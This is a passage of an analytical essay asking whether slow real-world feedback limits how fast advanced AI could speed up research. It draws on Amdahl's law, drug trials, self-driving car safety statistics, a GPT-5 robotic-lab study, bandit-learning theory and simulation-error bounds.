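A simple formula shows how much of this depends on the share of time spent waiting. Suppose a piece of work takes a total time *T*. Thinking takes up a fraction *p* of it, and waiting takes up the rest, 1 − *p*. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the work takes (1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

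speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, the term *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*) without ever exceeding it. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the same point about adding processors to a computer when part of a program has to run in sequence. For a research cycle that now takes 100 days, it gives these speed-ups:

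| Days of waiting in the cycle | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

If 90 days of a 100-day research cycle are spent waiting, infinitely fast thought saves at most ten days, and thinking ten times faster saves nine of them. If only 10 days are spent waiting, infinitely fast thought makes the whole cycle ten times faster. Two people could therefore agree about how clever a future AI will be and still disagree enormously about its effect on research, because they have different kinds of research in mind.

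The law also implies that a fast thinker has a strong reason to shorten the wait. Once thinking takes almost no time, almost all the remaining time is waiting, so halving the wait roughly doubles the speed. In the first row of the table, cutting the wait from 90 days to 45 would raise the limit from 1.11 to 2.22.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what would limit progress in a world with plenty of intelligence, just as a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. He also lists missing data, which intelligence can't make up for. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements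 to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws and people's habits hold back many technologies that work. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such as how many transistors fit on a chip.

Only some of these limits are delays. If a system is chaotic enough, nobody can learn to predict it by waiting, as Kahneman and Klein concluded about political forecasts decades ahead. Premise 2 concerns the first limit and one part of the human constraints, the time spent waiting for people.

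Amodei guesses that powerful AI could give biology the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. His main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. They lacked the insight, and an AI might have had it much sooner. But CRISPR is a success chosen after the fact. A count of the promising ideas that failed in the laboratory would better show how much of the work in biology is thinking.

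By Amdahl's law, biology can speed up tenfold only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most a tenth of the time it takes today. Amodei seems to have a slightly different limit in mind. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both amount to a hundredfold speed-up or more, so he can't simply be capping the rate. The cases differ because he thinks a minimum number of slow rounds, done in sequence, remains for "things that can't be deduced logically". If a discovery takes five rounds of trial and error and each round lasts at least six months, it takes at least two and a half years, however many other projects run alongside it. Thousands of such projects could run in parallel and finish within a decade, but none could finish within a year.

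### Which delays can a capable system shorten?

Some delays come from physics or biology. Amodei notes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months or more, and those on people years, or decades when the long-term outcome matters. A capable system can't speed up the biology, but it could look for an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. Amodei thinks ageing research may most need a reliable biological marker of how fast a person is ageing, so that trials would not have to follow volunteers for decades.

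Early indicators can fail badly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died. Irregular heartbeats had predicted death well in untreated patients, but became useless as an indicator once doctors acted on them. Researchers have to wait for the late outcome at least once to find out whether an indicator still works under a new treatment. After that, they can skip the wait for similar treatments.

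Institutions set other delays. Regulators take months to review an application, and voters choose a government every four or five years. An AI could write the application overnight, but the regulator would still decide when to answer. Amodei points out that the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 were approved in nine months, far faster than usual, and thinks two months would have been possible. The pandemic helped, because trial volunteers caught the disease quickly enough to show whether the vaccines worked. Governments can shorten institutional delays, so these are not fixed in the way a cell's metabolism is. But an AI can't shorten them unless it persuades people to change the rules, and some of them exist to give side effects time to appear.

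The easiest delays to shorten come from habit or cost. Laboratories stand idle at night, and a scientist may test only ten samples a week because the lab has only two technicians. Money and automation can remove much of this delay. *Think Twice* cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within six years. It offers a guess, which it acknowledges is subjective, that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. Physical processes were no faster in the 1940s than in the 1930s, but governments had hired more researchers and spent more on them. AI could add researchers more cheaply than a wartime government could, although somebody would still have to build the robots and laboratories for them to use.

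A drug trial usually contains delays of every sort. The sponsor spends months recruiting patients because it pays for only a few hospitals, a committee reviews the plan at its next monthly meeting, and then researchers must wait for the disease to take its course. The first two delays could be shortened, so the time a trial takes today is only an upper bound on how long an AI would have to wait for the results, and often a loose one. Sceptics overstate their case when they treat that time as a fixed limit.

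### The reply that fewer experiments are enough

Amdahl's law assumes that the same steps are done in the same order. A cleverer researcher might skip some of them. This is the main argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

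They accept that faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for some results. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, and a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. But they argue that thinking can replace some experiments. A good reasoner may find that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It may combine several tests in one and work out afterwards what the results mean. Or it may build something that works whichever of its guesses is right, as engineers did when they gave GPS satellites one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

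If a project takes *n* rounds in sequence, each with *w* days of waiting and *t* days of thinking at human speed, an AI that thinks *s* times faster than a person would finish it in *n*(*w* + *t*/*s*) days. Ten rounds, each with 90 days of waiting and 10 of thinking, take a human team 1,000 days. Infinitely fast thinking would cut that to 900. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only four rounds, the project would take 360 days, and halving each wait as well would reduce that to 180. The project would then be about 5.6 times faster, compared with 1.11 times faster from the increase in thinking speed alone.

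Human engineers already rely more on careful thought when they can't run many trials. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software, which programmers release half-broken and repair as they go, with space probes, which engineers spend years getting right because they can't easily send another. They also cite Einstein's general theory of relativity. They think careful thinkers could tell it was right even before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had not.

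The history of that theory supports them but also shows the danger. In 1911, before he had finished the theory, Einstein predicted only half as much bending of starlight as the final version gives, so a successful eclipse expedition in the next few years would have contradicted him. He corrected the figure in 1915 by thinking further, without any eclipse observations, but until then anyone who relied on the best thinker available would have had the wrong figure.

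Their other historical case, the Human Genome Project, shows a smaller speed-up than they suggest. It is an excellent example of people attacking a bottleneck, since improved methods and equipment let scientists map most of the genome in the last two years and finish two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan. But developing those methods took most of the time, so the project as a whole went only 15/13, or about 1.15, times as fast as planned.

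The reply is strongest where a good theory connects what people have observed to what they haven't. Engineers can design a probe for a planet nobody has visited because gravity works the same way there. Decisions that call for judgement rarely have such a theory behind them. A firm deciding whether to enter a foreign market has no equivalent of the equations of motion, so further thought about its existing data will stop yielding useful conclusions sooner than it would in physics. A capable AI could probably still manage with fewer outcomes than a person, but how many fewer is uncertain, and the supplement's examples don't measure it.

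### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where safety slowed each round of practice. This example is unusually good for testing premise 2 because researchers have quantified how much experience self-driving takes.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the probability of getting through *n* miles is *R*ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, the testers need a death-free distance so long that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of managing it:

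*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*), with *R* = 0.9999999891

This gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, if it was the same as that of human drivers. Testers would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

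These durations depend almost entirely on the number of cars. Kalra observed in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that a fleet of 10,000 would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it now covers 1.3 million miles in less than three days. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 8.8 billion would take about 42 years.

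In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. By its own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind Waymo's safety figures has been peer reviewed. It also cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

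Waymo's injury figures are an early indicator, like those medical researchers look for. Human drivers injure people about 70 times as often as they kill them, so by the same formula, about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a driverless car injures people no more often than a human driver does. Injuries predict deaths well for human drivers but may predict them less well for a machine, which could be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions and still make a rare catastrophic mistake.

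Driving decisions usually show their results quickly, so the wait came from the small size of the fleet. It stayed small because self-driving cars were expensive and nobody wanted thousands of unproven ones on the streets. Each expansion depended on the safety record of the one before. RAND describes the dilemma this creates for regulators. Allowing the cars on the road before they are quite as safe as human drivers might save lives overall if they improved faster as a result, but one terrible crash could turn the public against them and stop the industry.

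So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the developers could not set the pace on their own. But caution and cost set it, and a society in more of a hurry could have chosen a faster one. Proving that a car is safe is also different from making it safe. A developer can learn a great deal from near misses long before its cars have driven enough miles to show statistically that they are safe, and every major change to the software leaves some doubt about how far the old miles still count. Kalra and Paddock's figures mostly measure the time needed to prove safety, so they provide little evidence about how long learning takes, which is what the bottleneck argument depends on.

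### Protein recipes and drug trials

Biological processes caused only a small part of the delay in a recent experiment, even though premise 2 should hold better in biology, where delays come from living things. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes connecting GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals instead of in living cells.

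GPT-5 wrote a batch of recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture had made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch. The system completed six rounds in six months, testing 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more of it.

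Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, out of six months. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so incubation took up roughly 4% of a round. If everything else had taken no time, each round would have been 24 times faster. Some of the remaining time was unavoidable, because robots need time to fill and measure over a hundred plates. But money and better organisation could clearly have shortened much of it. Smith and colleagues describe staff changing chemical solutions that the robots dispensed badly, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, and improving the cell extract between rounds. Incubations sometimes ran to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy with other work.

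The study is weaker evidence that a clever experimenter needs fewer experiments. The holders of the previous record had tested 1,231 recipes, and GPT-5 and the robots tested about 24 times as many to beat them (Buntz 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). GPT-5 did save some trial and error by reasoning. Before it had seen the earlier team's results, it suggested replacing an expensive set of ingredients with cheaper relatives, a substitution that had been central to that team's success. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the earlier team's paper, and also improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Michael Jewett, who led the earlier team, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

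In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's proposed designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and later rounds improved without any scoring. Smith and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, but their results give no sign that the scoring model could tell good experiments from bad ones before seeing the outcome.

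OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists other limits. The result covers one protein and one production system, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The task also suited fast learning unusually well, because a machine could measure the outcome as a single number the next day and a bad recipe harmed no patients.

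A drug trial has none of these advantages. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many patients, and a smaller trial fills faster. But measuring five-year survival takes five years even for an excellent drug, unless doctors can trust an earlier measure in its place.

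Amodei expects an effective drug to take about a year from start to finish and to need only "a few tries". Three tries in sequence would take three years, which fits his forecast of 5 to 10 years for transforming medicine. GPT-5 needed six rounds to improve one protein recipe, and six rounds at a year each would take six years. If a treatment's benefit appeared only after a decade, six rounds would take sixty years.

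## Many copies learning at once

Copies of an AI system can share what they learn much more completely than people can. A surgeon who has done 5,000 operations can describe what she does and let a younger colleague watch, but he will still need years of operating to acquire her skill. Such sharing between copies is the most obvious challenge to premise 3, that nothing can substitute for slow outcomes.

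Copies of a model have the same weights. Suppose a thousand of them deal with different customers, and each records what it did and how things turned out. A central computer can calculate how each record should change the weights, combine the changes and send the new weights to every copy. Each copy then behaves roughly as if it had dealt with every customer itself. AI companies already do this during reinforcement learning, when many copies attempt problems at the same time.

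In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to run millions of automated researchers, which would learn from one another in parallel and quickly build up the equivalent of millennia of experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that once AI can learn on the job as people do, there might be "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion" without any further progress in algorithms, because the AI would combine the experience of every copy across the economy. Reed counts Patel as an ally, since both think the experience has to come from real work. But if millions of copies can gather it at once, the need for real work doesn't by itself make takeoff slow.

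### What deployed systems learn from use

As of late 2026, deployed systems learn from use in limited ways. Chatbots and agents save notes about a user or a project and read them in later sessions. AI companies train new models partly on the conversations of customers who allow it. Where feedback is quick, companies can retrain models often. The code editor Cursor, for example, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor has trained it on whether users accept its suggestions and has released new versions several times a day.

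This is still far from what Patel describes. A model's weights normally stay fixed between releases, so what one copy discovers doesn't reach the others unless somebody puts it in a shared file. In August 2026, Patel was still predicting what would change once AI could accumulate experience across sessions (*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, 2026). He had pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that AI companies were still buying environments to teach models web browsing and financial modelling in Excel, which would be a strange use of money if models were about to pick up such skills at work.

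Both ways of storing experience have weaknesses. In an article for Forethought, Davidson writes that models learn quite efficiently from material in their context window, but less flexibly than people do and over shorter periods. What models learn through changes to their weights lasts longer but takes many more examples. For example, models understand the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. The original paper alone would have taught them much less. So if only one copy in a million experiences an unusual disaster, training on its report may teach the next version very little.

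The outcomes are often missing too. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer rarely comes back two years later to report how the job went. A company could pool all such conversations perfectly and still know the results of very few of the million pieces of advice it had collected.

### Three hundred years in four months

Davidson proposes getting real-world experience quickly by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would capture 4,000 months of work, or 333 years, which he rounds to 300. He assumes that the whole world cooperates and that AI by then has the efficient learning algorithm he expects, which transfers to new jobs. In his account, this happens after the software intelligence explosion, so a delay in collecting the recordings would slow AI's spread through the economy but not the explosion.

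The recordings would cover a very wide range of situations. A nurse sees the patients of one or two wards, while 1,000 nurses in different hospitals see almost everything that nurses deal with. The recordings would also capture rare events. Something that happens to a worker once every 40 years on average should turn up about eight times in 333 years of recordings, whereas an apprentice who watched one worker for four months would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it. Pooling can also produce more experience than any person has had time to gain. Davidson points out that nobody can have ten years' experience of a brand-new technique, but thousands of copies could practise it in parallel.

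However, the recordings can't connect any decision to a result that takes longer than four months. If a result takes *d* months to appear, the recordings include it only for decisions made in the first 4 − *d* months. That is three quarters of decisions when results take one month, and a quarter when they take three. Recording 10,000 people instead would give over 3,000 years of experience but leave these fractions unchanged. A thousand recorded managers would conduct many thousands of job interviews, but the AI would never see how any of their hires performed in their second year.

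Demographers estimate life expectancy by combining this year's death rates at every age, so they don't have to follow a generation of babies for a century. An AI could study careers and projects in a similar way, by combining records of managers at different stages. Some would be starting projects, others would be halfway through, and a few would be dealing with the failure of something they had approved three years earlier. This works well if the state of a project at the halfway point shows whatever matters about how it began, and if conditions stay about the same. It works badly for a failed merger, because the people cleaning up may not know which early decision ruined it.

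Some jobs also have too few people to learn from quickly. Davidson accepts that AI would learn role-specific skills more slowly, because it would have to shadow the one person in the role, as an apprentice does. There are easily 1,000 auditors to record, but the Bank of England has only one governor, and recording that person for four months would give four months of experience.

Finally, recordings show only what people chose to do. If every doctor avoids a certain treatment, no amount of footage will show whether it works. Copies that make decisions themselves could try the treatment, so they could learn more from deployment than from recordings, but their mistakes would harm real patients.

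### Would firms share their data?

Davidson thinks whether companies will share their data is a bigger uncertainty than how long it will take to record. Many companies rely on private data to protect them from competitors. If they gave it to an AI company, the resulting system could work for their rivals. Davidson says the winning way to sell AI to businesses at present is to promise never to train on their data.

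His first reply is that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner. A system trained on many firms' data would create far more value than any of those firms could earn alone, and the AI company could pay in shares. But he also gives an example in which firms fail to reach a deal that would make all of them much better off. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, but the third firm controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4 of that. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, compared with $2 before. An equal split of the $9 would give each firm $3, so each would rather be the one that holds out for $4. Davidson is unsure how realistic this is.

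He finds his second reply more convincing. The AI company could train a separate system on each firm's data and let only that firm use it. Such deals seem likely, but they give up much of the benefit of pooling. If the 1,000 recorded workers were spread evenly over 20 firms with exclusive deals, each system would learn from 50 workers, with about 17 years of experience between them. It would also learn only one firm's way of doing things.

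Distrust, resistance from employees and legal barriers could still delay adoption, though Davidson thinks the law is a weak obstacle because companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data. He expects competition to overcome most of the resistance, since firms that hold out will struggle once a rival has adopted AI. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. The argument is much weaker for courts, ministries and armies, which don't risk losing customers to a rival. Reed cites Ukraine as a data holder that already uses its bargaining power, and a country at war has reason to limit who learns from its records.

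### How many rounds does a pooled learner need?

Even with perfect sharing, copies have to wait for results, and mathematicians have worked out how many times a learner must wait in some simple problems. The best known of these is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Trying an option provides information, but a worse option pays less on average than the best one. The standard measure of performance is regret, which is how much less the learner earns in total than if it had always chosen the best option.

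Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how late results affect regret, the shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. If each option's results are independent draws with a fixed average, the delay increases regret by at most the largest number of results outstanding at any one time, multiplied by how much worse the wrong option is. Suppose a clinic treats ten patients a day with one of two drugs and learns a year later whether each patient recovered. At most about 3,650 results are outstanding at once. If the worse drug cures 10 percentage points fewer patients, the delay leads to at most about 365 fewer cures, however long the clinic stays open.

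Medical researchers often treat patients in large groups, and use each group's results to plan the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked how many groups a learner needs when it has two treatments and *T* patients. In their method, each early group splits its patients evenly between the treatments. Once one treatment is clearly ahead, everyone else receives it, and the last group receives whichever looks better even if the difference is still uncertain. With *M* groups of well-chosen sizes, the worst-case regret is about

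*T*^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. A learner that saw every result before choosing again would have a regret of about √*T*, or *T* to the power of one half. The gap between the two exponents roughly halves with each extra group, so it soon becomes negligible. The number of groups needed is about log₂ log *T*, which grows extremely slowly.

For a million patients, log₂ log *T* is 3.8, so four groups are about enough. The table assumes every result takes a year. Its figures include the logarithmic factor but leave out constants, so the regrets are useful mainly for comparison.

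| Groups | Years of waiting before the final choice | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 3 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 4 | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 (one patient at a time) | 999,999 | 1,000 |

With four groups, the first has about 2,700 patients, the second brings the total to about 37,000, and the third brings it to about 139,000. The other 861,000 patients form the fourth group and get the treatment that looks better. A learner that treated one patient at a time would need almost a million years, compared with three for a pooled learner. Perchet and colleagues make a similar comparison for a real kind of study that measures results six months after treatment. Such a study would take 1.5 years with their group sizes, but 28 years with an established method that uses up to 56 groups.

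*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to more than two options. It also proved that a learner needs at least about log log *T* groups, even if it chooses each group's size as it goes along. In a simulation with 50,000 trials and three options, four groups did nearly as well as a method that updated after every trial. Meeting a stricter standard, which requires especially low regret when one option is clearly better, takes more groups. For a million trials, the paper's formulas give between 5 and 14, again ignoring constants.

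This seriously weakens premise 3. One large group and a single year's wait would usually be enough to identify the better treatment, and the extra rounds only reduce the number of people who get the worse one. A developer willing to accept more harm from mistakes could therefore finish after one feedback delay. Adding copies can't shorten that delay, so if results take four years, the learner still waits four years.

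### When the world keeps changing

Those results rely on each option's average payoff staying the same. Joulani and colleagues also studied the opposite extreme, in which outcomes can follow any pattern, including one an opponent designed to defeat the learner. Theorists call these problems adversarial, but customers whose tastes keep shifting can have a similar effect without any hostility.

In adversarial problems, delay multiplies the cost. If results arrive τ decisions late, the method that Joulani and colleagues analyse runs τ + 1 separate learners in turn, each of which waits for its own result before deciding again. Suppose that a learner with no delay has a regret of *c*√*n* after *n* decisions, where *c* is a constant. Each of the separate learners makes only *n*/(τ + 1) decisions, so their combined regret is

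(τ + 1) × *c*√(*n*/(τ + 1)) = *c*√((τ + 1)*n*)

This is √(τ + 1) times the regret without delay. With one decision a day and a one-year delay, τ is 365, so the regret is about 19 times as large.

The formula also implies that extra copies would not lower the average regret per decision. Suppose *k* copies each make one decision a day for *D* days, and each result takes *L* days to arrive. Then *n* is *kD* and τ is about *kL*, so the average regret per decision is about *c*√(*L*/*D*), which depends on how many delays have passed and not on the number of copies. After ten years with a one-year delay, a million copies would do no better per decision than one copy.

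This is a worst case that real markets rarely match. Joulani and colleagues had proof that no method could do better, but only for problems where the learner eventually finds out how every option would have turned out. They believed that the contrast between adding and multiplying holds more widely. Most slow decisions probably lie between the extremes, in a world that changes but keeps some of its regularities. The faster the world changes, the sooner the copies' pooled experience goes out of date while they wait for more.

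### When each step depends on the last

A bandit problem consists of separate choices, but starting a company or treating a chronic disease involves a series of steps, each of which can be reached only if the previous one succeeds. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied learners facing such a series. In each round, the learner tries a strategy on a large batch of cases and can change it only after the round ends. They proved that in the worst case the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to the number of steps. Within practical limits, increasing the batch size helps only a little.

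A combination lock with 60 dials illustrates the reason. Each dial has ten positions, and nobody can tell whether a later dial is right until all the earlier ones are. A million copies can try every combination of the first six dials in one round, since 10⁶ is a million. In the next round they set those six correctly and try the next six, so they need ten rounds to open the lock. A billion copies can try nine dials at a time and need seven rounds. If each round takes a year, a thousand times as many copies shorten the work from ten years to seven.

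Huang and colleagues give a medical example. If the first stage of a treatment fails, the patient may refuse to continue, leaving few patients from whom to learn about the second stage. Their results also show that copies must behave differently from one another to be much use. When every copy follows the same fixed strategy, they need more rounds, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the environment.

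A learner can get around the limit if it can start in the middle. Huang and colleagues note that the number of rounds may fall if the starting situations already cover all the later ones. A hospital has patients at every stage of a disease, and a large investor can buy companies of any age, so copies could often study all the steps at once. But this works only for situations that people have already reached. If nobody has got a patient past the third stage, there are no fourth-stage patients to study. An AI catching up with human experts can study the late stages their work has produced, but once it overtakes them, it must reach each new stage in turn. Forecasts of rapid takeoff concern progress beyond human ability, where this shortcut is least available.

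### One economy, one election

Copies help least when all their outcomes have the same cause. Statisticians can express this with the correlation between outcomes, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. When every pair among *n* outcomes has correlation ρ, an average over all of them is only as informative as an average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million outcomes are worth about ten.

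Suppose a million copies of an AI had approved American mortgages in 2005. For a year or two, almost any borrower would have looked safe in their records. Then house prices fell across the country, and many loans went bad for the same reason. The copies would have learned a lot about which borrowers default first in a crash, but they would have seen only one crash.

An election is a more extreme case, because a thousand copies advising one presidential campaign all get the same result. Reed cites becoming president as an example of a skill that only voters can score. Copies could get more practice in smaller contests, since Americans elect people to roughly half a million posts. What they learned about leaflets and canvassing might carry over to a national campaign. But they would learn little from a school board race about handling a televised debate or a foreign crisis in October, and the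 next presidential election would be four years away.

Central banks have the same difficulty. A central bank sets one main interest rate at a time, and the full effect on inflation takes a year or more to appear. It can't raise the rate for half the country and compare. Copies in several dozen central banks could learn more by pooling their results than from one bank's experience, but the banks' outcomes are far from independent. Inflation rose in most of the world in 2021 and 2022, partly because the pandemic disrupted supplies everywhere and the war in Ukraine pushed up energy prices.

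## Practice in simulations and on records of the past

Nobody can hold extra presidential elections for an AI system to practise on, however many copies of it there are. But the system could run thousands of simulated elections. It could also predict the results of past elections from what people knew at the time, then check its answers. Premise 3 of the experience bottleneck has to rule out both methods.

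### Thousands of years in a few months

AI systems have already had far more simulated practice than a person could get in a lifetime. AlphaZero mastered chess within four hours of a nine-hour training run, during which it played 44 million games against itself. A person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 5,000 years to play that many. OpenAI Five, a system for the team computer game Dota 2, gained about 45,000 years of playing experience in ten months and beat the world champions in April 2019. Six months later, OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice, completed in several months.

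In chess and Dota, an AI can practise under the same conditions it will play in, because programmers can write down the rules of chess completely and OpenAI Five trained in the actual game software. The robot hand was harder to simulate, because nobody knows exactly how a rubber fingertip slides over plastic. OpenAI dealt with this by deliberately training the network in many different inaccurate simulations. Training began with one simulated hand and cube, and as the network improved, the software widened the range of cube sizes, weights, friction and lighting. By the end, the network had trained on enough variation to control the real hand as well. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when this took 15 turns and in 20% when it took 26, and it kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it.

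A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only the movements. The method also requires someone to know roughly what the simulation might get wrong. Engineers can list the things that affect a grip, but a firm planning to enter a foreign market might vary prices and wages in its simulation and then lose its customers to a boycott nobody had thought to include.

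### Simulators learned from recordings

When nobody can write down the rules, a network may be able to learn them from recordings. Such a network, called a world model, predicts what will happen after a given action, and another network can then practise on its predictions.

The best recent example is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They used Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials and make tools from them. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer system that could do it, but that system practised for up to 100 million steps in the game. Dreamer 4 did not practise in the game, and its world model instead learned to predict the next video frame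 from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first copied the human players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long sessions of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A version that had only copied people did worse, especially at the harder steps, so the agent learned something from simulated practice that it had not learned from the recordings alone. But the researchers also gave it a list of intermediate tasks in the right order, so it learned to carry out the steps of a long plan that people had written.

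The world model was good over short periods. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. However, Dreamer 4's world stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a much wider range of worlds from written descriptions and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. Hafner and colleagues object that such models still simulate the exact physics of objects poorly, and that Genie 3 lets a user do little more than move the camera and press a general "interact" button.

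Both systems learn from video, where the effects of an action usually appear within a second. A world model for company mergers would need records of many mergers, including what each side knew and did, and how the merger had turned out five years later. There are far fewer large mergers to learn from than examples of falling objects in video.

### Small errors and long plans

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh worked out how far a simulator's errors can mislead a learner in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Suppose a learner follows some fixed strategy for *H* steps and can earn between 0 and 1 point at each. At every step, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most ε, and its estimate of the points is wrong by at most δ. In its standard form, their simulation lemma says that

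|real value − simulated value| ≤ *H*δ + ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2

The first term adds up the errors in the points. The second accounts for the probability, at most ε at each step, that the simulation departs from what would really have happened, after which every later step may also be wrong. A departure at the first step can affect up to *H* − 1 later steps, one at the second can affect up to *H* − 2, and so on, and these numbers add up to *H*(*H* − 1)/2.

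If the simulator gets the points right and ε is 1%, the limits are as follows.

| Steps in the plan | Most points available | Largest error | Largest error as a share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 49.5% |

Lengthening a plan from 10 steps to 100 can make the error 110 times as large. Keeping the error at 4.5% of the points over 100 steps would require a simulator 11 times as accurate at each step. A learner that uses the simulator to choose its strategy can lose up to twice the error in the table, because the simulator's scores may be too low for the best strategy and too high for the one the learner picks. For 100 steps, that loss is nearly all the points.

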